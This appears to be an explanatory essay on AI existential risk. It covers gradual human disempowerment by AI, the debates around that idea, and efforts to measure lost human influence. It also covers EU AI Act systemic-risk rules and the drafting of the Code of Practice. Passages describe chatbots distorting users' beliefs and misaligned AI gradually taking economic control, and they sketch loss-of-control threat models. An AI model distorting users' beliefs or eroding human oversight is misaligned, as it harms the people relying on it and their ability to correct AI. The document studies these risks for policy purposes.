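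Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of existential risk call for different institutions. She proposes a system of central control for decisive risk, similar to that for nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for its development and a coordinated emergency response. She wants accumulative risk handled by a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, modeled on how financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would combine the two approaches, using existing institutions where possible.

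The sector bodies have to share information because a risk can look negligible in every sector and still be large in total. Vredenburgh describes a similar problem with the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids choices that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. A regulator who judges each new AI product separately will probably approve it, because one product adds little risk and may bring large benefits, but might call for caution after considering all the products together. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the total risk, and Kasirzadeh does not say who that would be or what powers they would have.

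Vredenburgh also warns against waiting for an accident to produce better rules. A serious accident might well persuade governments to restrict an obviously dangerous technology. But with accumulative risk, society may absorb each small failure until it is close to the tipping point, and the first accident to alarm everyone could be the collapse itself.

Companies could provide some of the information. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) develops measurable indicators of what large companies do to help society withstand the risks of AI agents. It stresses that resilience is always specific to a particular threat. A country may be well prepared for cyberattacks but badly prepared for mass unemployment, so a single score would mean little.

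Monitoring can also cause one of the harms it is supposed to prevent, because a network that recorded everyone's use of AI would add to the surveillance and distrust in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Li and colleagues warn that detecting a slow change in someone's behaviour may require a long record of private conversations, and they recommend collecting as little data as possible, with consent and time limits. The sector bodies could avoid most of this problem by monitoring institutions instead of individuals. They would not have to read anyone's messages to learn how many hospitals rely on one AI supplier, or how long a benefits office takes to correct a wrong decision.

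## How people could lose control without a takeover: gradual disempowerment

In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, everyday harms weaken society until it collapses. People could also lose control of their future without such a collapse, while the economy grows. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces the people these depend on. It requires no takeover by a superintelligence, and nobody has to intend it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025).

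They consider a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe, even if people survive it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows that people might remain numerous and well off while losing any meaningful say over civilisation's direction. It counts them as permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence.

### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues argue as follows:

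1. Economies, states and other large systems currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
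4. These systems already reward some results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

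The central idea is that people have influence partly because they are needed. This influence is harder to notice than that of voters and customers, because no society has ever been without it. A government that ruins its workers has less to tax, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, explained the idea on the podcast 80,000 Hours in January 2026. He said that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could stop educating its citizens or letting them vote without becoming poorer or militarily weaker.

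Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold their work by striking, leaving or refusing orders. Duvenaud said that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," but slavery is a counterexample, because plantation owners depended on enslaved people and forced them to work with violence. The second claim is therefore most convincing for societies where workers already have rights. Slavery does not refute the paper's conclusion, though, because people whose work nobody needs have nothing to withhold.

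### The economy

In the United States, workers receive about 60% of gross domestic product, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies have to attract workers and sell to them, so they largely produce what people want. If AI replaces most workers, people will have less to spend, and companies will have more reason to serve other companies, governments and perhaps AI systems that make their own purchases.

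Competition would push employers to replace even workers they like, since a firm with slower and costlier staff loses business to its rivals. Duvenaud thinks that once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that lets a person operate will look irresponsible. He also expects investors to stop paying for human education when machines look like a better investment.

Many economists would object that the amount of work to be done isn't fixed. If AI were better at everything, people could still do the tasks where its advantage was smallest, and both sides would gain from the trade. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but points out that hiring and supervising people also has costs, which could exceed the value of their work. Even if it were legal, few employers would want to hire 12-year-olds for a dollar an hour. Wages could also fall below the price of food and housing, even if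 the economists were right that people could still find work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people control all of them. Later it produces 1,000, of which people control 200, while AI-run companies reinvest the rest without any real human say. People are twice as rich but control only a fifth of the economy, which is relative disempowerment. If those companies then buy so much land and energy that everything people need costs five times as much, 200 units buy only what 40 used to. People are then poorer than at the start, which is absolute disempowerment.

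### The state

Modern states depend heavily on taxes that people pay from their earnings. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have more reason to please those companies and less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Some oil-rich states already get most of their revenue from oil rather than their citizens' work, and many of them give their citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of revenue.

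States also need people to enforce their decisions. A ruler who wanted to watch a whole population used to need thousands of informers and police officers, some of whom might sympathise with protesters. AI could read messages and track faces in their place. Officials might also let AI draft and interpret laws until they no longer understood the rules they were formally in charge of.

Many people hope that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would replace lost wages. Duvenaud worries that if it were people's only income, groups could get richer only by campaigning for a larger payment. He also worries that this would make politics less stable and give governments a reason to weaken their citizens' influence.

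### Culture

Culture, in this argument, includes the stories, customs and beliefs that people pass on to each other. In the past, a group whose customs ruined its members tended to shrink or adopt better customs from its neighbours. Duvenaud thinks this pressure has already weakened, because people are richer and increasingly share one global culture.

Until now, every belief has needed people to hold it and pass it on, which has limited the spread of beliefs that harm those people. AI could weaken this limit further. If AI systems write much of what people read and also exchange ideas with each other, a belief that harms people could spread without harming whatever spreads it. People will also spend more of their day talking to AI, so a popular chatbot's account of a controversial subject could become the standard one. Duvenaud compares this to earlier fights over the wording of Wikipedia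 articles.

Losses in one system can remove the remedies in another. People who lose their wages usually turn to the state for help, but a state that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to provide it. They could campaign for new laws, but companies that have grown rich from automation could pay for more persuasive campaigns. Duvenaud imagines a culture in which special protection for people counts as prejudice against machines. The connections between systems could also protect people, since voters who still influence the state can make it regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why these connections might work against people, but do not show that they will inevitably do so.

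### Why an obedient AI for everyone might not help

According to Duvenaud, people could end up with a future nobody wants even if every AI system were fully aligned with its owner, meaning that it did what the owner wanted. He gives clickbait as an example. Viewers often regret watching it, and its producers know it is poor, but anyone who makes longer educational videos loses viewers. Giving each producer an aligned AI assistant would not change which videos make money.

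This could happen between countries. In an invented example, two rivals each decide every year whether to leave important decisions to people or hand them to faster AI. The numbers measure how well each country does, with the first country's result listed first.

| | Second country keeps people in charge | Second country hands over |
|---|---|---|
| First country keeps people in charge | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
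| First country hands over | 12, 4 | 7, 7 |

Each country does better by handing over control, whatever the other country does, so both hand it over and end up with 7 instead of the 10 they would get if neither did. Their AI advisers can be perfectly obedient and still recommend this.

But countries face the same choice every year, so each can threaten to hand over authority permanently if the other does. A country that cheats then gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. If each country values next year at least 40% as much as this year, neither has a reason to cheat. The agreement is harder to sustain if cheating is hard to detect. If the other side takes five years to notice, each country must value next year at least 83% as much as this year. A slow transfer of authority inside ministries and armies could easily go unnoticed for that long.

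AI could also help governments detect cheating and negotiate. Duvenaud calls good advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, and says it is unclear whether better coordination or stronger competition would win. He also doubts that governments would let everyone have a fully loyal AI. Most people agree that AI should not help terrorists build bombs, but a government might also forbid it from helping to organise an effective protest.

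### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Tom Davidson, who has also studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, doubts that everyone would lose influence in this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls rough notes, he accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own companies and other capital. All income would go to these human owners if AI systems earned no wages. Even if AI systems were paid, competition between systems that are easy to copy could push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. He thinks this money would also let people keep control of culture, because they would decide what to watch and buy.

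Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so economic power could become extremely concentrated. He doubts that the owners and leaders at the top would lose control too. Perhaps a few dozen people run the governments and companies leading in AI, and truthful AI could warn them of the danger and help them agree on how to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

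Defenders of the paper reply that property rights depend on the state. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot. Davidson's economic safeguard, the tax, also depends on the political one, because it requires a government that still answers to its voters.

People may also keep formal authority but lose the power that went with it. British officials collect taxes in the name of the King, who has no say in how the government spends them. The heads of an AI-run state could end up in a similar position. However, the way English kings lost power resembles a takeover at least as much as a slow drift. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

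Another objection is that voters could stop the process. If a large majority of Americans wanted to keep people in charge of some decision, Congress could pass a law requiring it. This is a good objection as long as elections still decide who governs and voters notice what they are losing. It is less convincing if officials increasingly rely on AI for advice. Politicians may simply approve what AI systems propose if the systems serve the government as a whole, and the country moves towards dictatorship if they obey the president personally.

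Davidson also thinks people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens, whereas a takeover or coup might leave no time. That is true only if they notice while they can still strike, vote effectively or refuse orders. He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, because well-aligned AI could govern better than selfish and narrow-minded people. Someone who values self-government, and not only good decisions, could object even if the AI governed well.

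He then tries to make the best case for the paper and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. People adopt beliefs that justify what they profit from, and prefer AI that plays down the danger. Slightly misaligned AI systems that do not seek power gradually take a larger share of the economy for purposes that nobody values.

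For most people, Davidson's outcome differs little from the paper's. Someone with no work, capital or political influence gains little from a few dozen humans staying in control. Whether those few also lose control matters mainly because it affects whether anyone could later reverse the process.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, leave out public resistance. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. He finds this implausible because people interpret what is happening to them and act on their interpretation.

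The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance to AI. Activists have gone on hunger strike, some people in the industry have tried to corrupt the data that AI companies train on, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

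He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates more strictly and has stronger social security than the United States, while China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate. AI could therefore spread at different speeds and with different effects in each, which makes a single worldwide process of gradual disempowerment less likely.

Conflict could also arise within a country. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, opposed by people who have lost work or independence because of it. Close relationships with chatbots could enlarge both groups, because some users would become attached to the chatbots while others would resent being steered by them.

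Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a possible break in social development that people cause because they expect superhuman AI. Similarly, customers who expect a bank to fail can bankrupt it by rushing to withdraw their money. But people who fear disempowerment might act in ways that prevent it.

Not all of Jedlička's historical examples support optimism. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he warns that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. The writers' strike succeeded because studios needed writers, so it supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people have influence when others need their work. A strike would achieve little against a studio that could make equally popular films without writers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-assisted security forces to make revolts harder, although Jedlička thinks they give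 conflict too little attention.

Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, so Davidson's advice to respond as problems emerge is riskier than it sounds. Jedlička acknowledges that he does not specify when any of his mechanisms would prevail. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will make human work unnecessary soon. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that by "normal" they did not mean unimportant. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their earlier work covered the present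 and near-term effects of AI, and they plan to publish a book on its medium-term future in 2027.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates four stages in the spread of a technology. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI. Early users then find uses for them, such as making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt, and software might become extremely personalised. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, because tests of a model's ability do not show whether a product built on it is useful.

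Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages will take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They expect more and more human work to consist of instructing and supervising AI. If so, companies would still need people, who would keep much of their influence.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues also assume gradual change, so slow adoption doesn't refute their argument, though it gives people more time to respond. When steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle, people moved to work that required thought. If AI can also do that work, it is less clear what they would do next. They could supervise AI for a while, but a company that used AI to supervise its AI might undercut one that paid people to do it.

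The effects on employment so far fit the normal-technology view better. As of October 2026, every country's economy still depended on human workers, and governments still needed their taxes. But Kulveit and colleagues would also expect this at such an early stage. A sustained fall in labour's share of income while output grew would be better evidence for their claims, especially if displaced workers did not find comparable work. Evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be that companies that adopted AI kept hiring people to direct it.

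People have taken up chatbots quickly, and ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025. But asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around AI. In a February 2026 poll cited by Jedlička, most Americans nevertheless said AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country. People could lose influence even if employment stays high, because someone can keep a job and a salary while approving decisions they no longer understand.

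### Who "humanity" is

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that present institutions roughly serve people, and set aside whether those institutions are just. People who work in AI ethics are likely to ask whom the institutions serve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that a single measure of human influence doesn't show how that influence is divided among people, and that someone has to judge whose interests count. If a few thousand owners and officials count as "humanity", billions of people could lose all influence without humanity counting as disempowered.

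In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues start from the unequal distribution of power among people. They want to measure how much power different groups have to shape AI, and who is affected as that power shifts. Such an index could record a loss of power for data workers or benefit claimants even if humans' total influence over machines stayed the same.

The Dutch benefits affair shows that being economically needed gives a small group little protection. Parents could claim the benefit only if they worked or studied, so the Dutch economy depended on many of them, but the tax authority still drove them into debt. A state needs workers in general, but it can mistreat tens of thousands of them without noticing any loss. Journalists, the ombudsman, a court and parliament helped the parents. States also support people who will never work, such as some severely disabled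 people, which shows that law and solidarity can protect people who have no economic leverage. Nobody knows how well such protections would survive if most voters had no economic leverage either.

Surveillance could plausibly be an early stage of disempowerment. A government that builds systems to monitor benefit claimants gains data and methods that it could later use to control everyone, with less need for their cooperation. Discrimination is less closely connected to disempowerment. A biased hiring tool shifts jobs from some people to others, but people's total influence over the economy may not change. Surveillance and discrimination are also wrong in themselves, as are the harms in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

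Some remedies would help with both problems. A rule that gave the Dutch officials the reasons for the model's output, and the time and authority to disagree with it, would have protected parents and kept people in control of the decision.

But keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee fairness. Officials, not the model, singled out Caribbean families as an "Antillean nest". If a carefully tested AI system treated such families better than the officials did, someone concerned about discrimination might want the system to decide, while someone worried about disempowerment might object. They could agree to let AI make routine decisions if people could appeal to an official with real power to overturn them.

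### Attempts to measure human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking each of the three systems. For the economy, researchers could follow labour's share of income, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. For culture, they could measure how much widely read or watched material comes mainly from AI. For the state, they could study how complicated laws become and how far governments rely on AI in policymaking, courts and security.

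*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts a call for research to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and to find the thresholds beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical. The paper considers gradual disempowerment in armed forces and concludes that researchers still need a formal framework to define it clearly.

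In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the research institute RAND propose a way to track human agency in collective decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and other group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question together, and minimal if losing any single member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

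Take an invented committee that decides by majority vote:

| Members | Minimal decisive coalitions | Only people | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 groups of 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 people, after two seats are abolished | 3 groups of 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 people and 2 AI systems | 10 groups of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 people and 3 AI systems | 10 groups of 3 | 0 | 1 |

Abolishing two seats on a five-person committee leaves fewer people with a say. If AI takes those two seats instead, the three remaining people can win a vote without its support only if they all agree. If AI takes a third seat, the AI systems can decide a vote by themselves and the people no longer can. Moon and Boudreaux also consider a less visible loss of control, in which AI chooses the options that reach the committee. This could happen even if all five voters were human, so the table would show no change.

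Their model has an end state in which one minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a single human dictator, so the measure would also detect the concentration of power that Davidson expects. They recommend that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether people could take back decisions, which would require keeping staff who know how to make those decisions.

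*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index for one person who relies on an AI adviser:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can now expect to achieve

The index measures both amounts by the person's original goals. If someone could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 7, the index is 3. Good advice lowers the index. The model does not cover an adviser that changes the person's goals, although that loss may be harder to notice.

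In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in practice. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or had written the original paper on gradual disempowerment. They used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it could distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements in the user's place, or lead the user to act against their own values. Losing a skill did not count as disempowerment, so the definition excludes someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars.

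Severe distortion of beliefs was the most common severe problem, and fewer than one in 1,000 conversations carried a risk of it. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked for the exact words of romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". Even a rare problem can affect many people. If one conversation in 2,000 carried a severe risk and 800 million people each had one conversation a week, there would be 400,000 such conversations each week.

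Among conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate or severe risks seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings could therefore unintentionally make it more disempowering, a small-scale example of the fourth claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

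These conversations show individuals giving up some of their judgement, which is different from humanity losing control of its institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the first could lead to the second. They expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people outright. If the people in those teams mostly relay what the AI proposes, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

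## What counts as systemic risk in the EU AI Act

No single actor is responsible for gradual disempowerment, which makes it difficult to legislate against, because a law has to specify who must do what. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places duties on the companies that make AI and the organisations that use it. Article 1 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's aims.

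The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model, such as GPT-4, is what a company gets from training. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and many systems contain a general-purpose model. The Act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, while most of its rules about discrimination apply to systems.

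### The definition and the threshold

A systemic risk in the Act's legal sense has three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
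- It can spread on a large scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is both broader and narrower than the ordinary meaning. Designing a pathogen with a leading model is ordinarily classed as misuse, but under the Act it is a central example of systemic risk. A market crash caused by thousands of simple trading programs would be systemic in the ordinary sense but not under the Act, because it would not depend on the most advanced models.

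Regulators cannot easily measure how capable a model is, so the Act uses the amount of computation in its training as a stand-in. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the tokens (pieces of text) it trained on, and the result by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that trained on 10 trillion tokens would be over the threshold:

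6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25.

With half as many parameters, the model would be below the threshold of 10^25 operations. A chip that did 400 trillion operations a second would take almost 800 years to reach that threshold, but 10,000 such chips would take about a month.

The threshold doesn't measure what a model does to people, and efficient training can produce a very capable model below it. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as powerful as some of the leading ones. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) points out that R1 fell below the threshold on DeepSeek's own figures. The European Commission could still designate R1 as a model with systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

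### What the makers of these models owe

Every maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Under Article 55, makers of models with systemic risk must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

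The Act does not explain in detail how to assess a systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission finished writing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle. A company identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the cycle before it puts the model on the market.

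A company that signs the code must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors write that companies which follow the Code enjoy a "presumption of compliance" with the Act. But according to the Code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that refuse to sign still have all the duties in Article 55 and must show in another way that they meet them.

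The AI Office can demand information from a company, run its own tests on a model and order the company to withdraw it. The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Where discrimination and privacy sit

The Act bans some uses of AI. Companies may not, for example, build face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, or use biometric data to infer someone's race or sexual orientation. The Act also bans some forms of social scoring, in which an organisation treats people badly because of a score based on their behaviour. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Breaking them carries the heaviest fines, up to 7% of turnover or €35 million.

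Below the bans, the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education and decisions about essential public benefits. Organisations may use AI for these purposes if they meet certain conditions. The company that supplies the system must manage its risks, check the data for bias, keep records and make it possible for a person to supervise it. The Dutch benefits model would probably belong in this category, though each country decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies.

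The GDPR still governs most uses of personal data, but it is often unclear how it applies to a model that has absorbed personal data from the internet. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, discusses an opinion on this question by Europe's data protection regulators in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The regulators said that a model could be anonymous, in which case the GDPR would not apply to the model itself, but that regulators would have to judge each case separately. Companies have to work out for themselves which precautions are necessary.

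Privacy law can also make discrimination harder to find. A firm that wants to know whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group usually needs to know who belongs to that group, and the GDPR tightly restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the exception to organisations that use those systems, and to other AI systems and models, where the data are strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. One of its examples is software that scores applications for public permits.

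### One model in two roles

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. A software firm builds a tool on it that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A supermarket chain then uses the tool to decide whom to interview. Because the tool profiles people, the firm can't avoid the high-risk category by calling the ranking a preparatory step.

| Who | Main duties | Owed to |
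|---|---|---|
| Model company | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | AI Office |
| Model company | Explain the model's abilities and limits | Software firm |
| Software firm | Manage risks, check for bias, keep technical records | National regulator |
| Software firm | Provide instructions and a way for people to supervise the tool | Supermarket |
| Supermarket | Use the tool as instructed and have a competent person supervise it | National regulator |
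| Supermarket | Tell applicants about the tool and explain its role in important decisions | Applicants |
| Firm and supermarket, as far as each handles personal data | Process it lawfully and fairly | Applicants, data protection regulator |

Suppose the model has learned from its training data to associate a minority dialect with low-paid jobs, so the tool ranks people who write in that dialect lower. The model company, which was testing whether the model could help build a weapon, may never have looked for this problem. The software firm has to look for it but cannot retrain the model. CDT argues that this leaves a gap, because the firm's duty to manage risks covers only those it can reasonably reduce by designing its own system differently or providing technical information.

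The firm has more options than CDT suggests. It could switch to another model, or use this one only to extract dates and qualifications. Requiring the model company to disclose what it knew about the bias would still help. According to CDT, the third draft of the Code required the company to document its efforts to detect bias but not to share that information with firms like this one.

An applicant who suspects discrimination can ask the supermarket for an explanation and sue it under equality law, which applies whether or not an employer uses AI. But the supermarket, as a private employer, does not have to study the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it, whereas a bank must do so before using AI to score individual borrowers. The company that built the model has no duty under the Act to the applicant in particular, although the bias began with its model.

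### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The Code's drafters decided which risks every signatory had to assess. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) told companies to treat six things as systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. They listed large-scale privacy violations among other risks that a company might identify. The second draft, which MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* examines, also listed privacy among the additional risks to consider.

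The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The final version calls four risks "specified", and signatories must always assess them:

- Weapons: the model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
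- Cyberattacks: the model could enable large and sophisticated attacks, for instance on power grids.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

| Version | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory, if illegal and on a large scale | Companies may add it |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory | Companies consider it as a further risk |
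| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Companies consider it and assess it fully if they find it systemic | Same as discrimination |

The final Code gives discrimination and privacy more weight than the third draft did. A company must use both as examples when it lists possible risks, then examine whether each has the features in the Act's definition of systemic risk. It may conclude that bias lacks those features because much weaker models are also biased, but it cannot dismiss the four specified risks in this way.

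The Code also lists characteristics that count towards calling a risk systemic, though none is essential. A risk may develop too fast for countermeasures, be impossible to reverse, or let a few people cause enormous harm. An engineered pathogen has all three characteristics, while discrimination in hiring usually has none of them. But discrimination grows with the number of people a model reaches, which is also on the list.

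Discrimination and the automation of AI research were separate items on the compulsory list in the first draft, but no longer are. Automated research worries people in AI safety because AI could then improve faster than anyone can supervise it. The four specified risks still partly cover both. Loss of control includes AI that creates or improves other AI on its own, and harmful manipulation includes exploiting people because of characteristics such as race or sex. But most discrimination in hiring falls outside the four risks, because an algorithm that rejects minority applicants isn't manipulating them.

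### The case for and against the change

*Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, 2025), a letter to the responsible commissioner, criticised the third draft and responded to three reasons given for making risks to rights optional. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and CDT's European office.

One reason was that the drafters wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by using safety frameworks that many companies already had. But according to the letter, all but one of the frameworks they cited fail to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Silva's study of company frameworks also found that few required action on discrimination. If the drafters rely on existing frameworks, they will leave out the risks that companies have neglected.

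The drafters also thought that other rules, including the AI Act's own rules for systems and the GDPR, dealt with these harms better. They have a point in the hiring example, because nobody can tell how many applicants a model will disadvantage without knowing how a particular employer uses it. But the model's maker has to deal with personal data and abusive images in the training data, because the software firm cannot remove them and often only the maker can inspect that data.

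The third reason was the legal definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The critics answered that the definition also mentions fundamental rights and reach, so a harm can become systemic because many people use a model. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports the critics by naming the spread of discriminatory content as an example and stating that systemic risk increases with both capabilities and reach. The politicians who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission to reject the drafters' narrow reading.

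CDT added that some bias grows with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against people who used it. This is good evidence that bias can satisfy even the narrow reading, but it doesn't show that every kind of bias does. The text of the Act supports the critics' view that rights risks belong in the assessment, though the drafters were also right that a bias found equally in old and simple models is hard to call "specific" to new ones.

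Companies also complained. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that several large ones had said they would not sign the second draft. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors thought the drafters were giving in to corporate pressure. They describe a workshop where a participant argued that lighter requirements would keep Europe from missing out on AI innovation.

But not all companies wanted to keep catastrophic risks and drop present harms. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, called the selected systemic risks a "fundamental issue" that would shut out smaller developers and researchers. It wanted companies to be free to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict technology years ahead. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in cheaper compliance for open models, and its argument resembled one that AI ethicists had used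 against the 2023 open letters.

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the final Code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and one of the Act's chief negotiators, said members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. But he and several colleagues in Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. These changes would weaken protection against both catastrophe and discrimination.

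### The International AI Safety Report

Both CDT and the 5Rights letter appealed to the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who was also one of the Code's lead drafters. The Act requires the Code to take international approaches into account. The report's 2025 edition listed privacy and environmental damage among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and it listed bias and loss of control under malfunctions.

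The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems. Its section on systemic risks covers only effects on the labour market and human autonomy, so it no longer supports the claim that experts class privacy as a systemic risk.

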